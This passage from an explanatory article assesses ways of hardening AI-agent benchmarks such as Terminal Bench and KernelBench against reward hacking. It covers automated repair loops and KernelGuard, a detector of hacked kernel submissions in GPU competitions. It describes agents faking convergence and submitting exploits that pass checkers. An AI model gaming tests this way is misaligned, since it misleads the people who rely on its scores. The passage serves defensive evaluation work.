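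Using a model as the solver reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Terminal Bench had a model solver, but the share of honest solutions that passed still fell from 76 to 65 percent, and the success rate of known attacks fell by about as many points. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The fixer added a test that compares gradients with a reference. The test stops programs that fake convergence, but it also rejects an honest solution that adds regularisation, a common way to keep the fitted weights small.

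The solver makes only one attempt after each repair, so a change that rejects one honest solution in ten will go unnoticed nine times out of ten. Designers could instead collect 20 varied honest solutions and rerun them all after each repair. If each solution independently had a one-in-ten chance of being rejected, at least one would expose the change 88 percent of the time. For KernelBench, the collection would need to include kernels compiled in every permitted way. Building it would take work, but the main KernelBench runs already occupied eight H200 GPUs for about two days, and the researchers put the cost of model use for the whole study at around $5,000.

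### Repairs during live competitions

KernelGuard is a defence for public kernel competitions, where the checking code is open and new attacks appear during the contest. It combines rules written by experts, checks for physically impossible speeds and a judge model that investigates submissions. When the judge is confident it has found a new trick, the finding becomes a fixed rule, which takes almost no resources to apply to later submissions.

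Baslak and colleagues report results from three competitions for AMD GPUs over 32 days. Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 percent) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37 percent) were hacks, a drop of almost 90 percent in the rate.

The comparison has no control group. A few participants running automated agents could account for thousands of submissions, and the rate might have fallen because they stopped. It might also have fallen because the contest entered another phase. The later figure would be too low if some entrants switched to tricks that nobody recognised. The drop is large enough that KernelGuard probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

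Neither percentage counts honest submissions that the system rejected. SinatrasC's *KernelGuard* offers the rule-based detector in a default version and a stricter review version that catches more hacks. Sending doubtful cases to a person seems sensible in a competition, where someone could lose a prize because of a false rejection.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

The 0 percent success rate on KernelBench applies to the 133 attacks tested. Even if future attacks resembled these, a true success rate of up to about 2 percent would be compatible with the result. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, all 133 attempts would fail 88 percent of the time, but an agent with 1,000 tries would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

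The test also gave the attackers no feedback. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the checker. This is a fair test of the case they intended to study, in which a model submits a single program without seeing the checker. The experiment did not include an agent that learns whether each attempt passed and could adapt.

The loop's own hacker was also still finding new attacks when the researchers stopped the full KernelBench run after about a day. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has likewise found that new exploits follow each patch to its benchmark and are often harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues recommend updating the hacker model as stronger models appear, which means repeating the repair for as long as the benchmark is in use.
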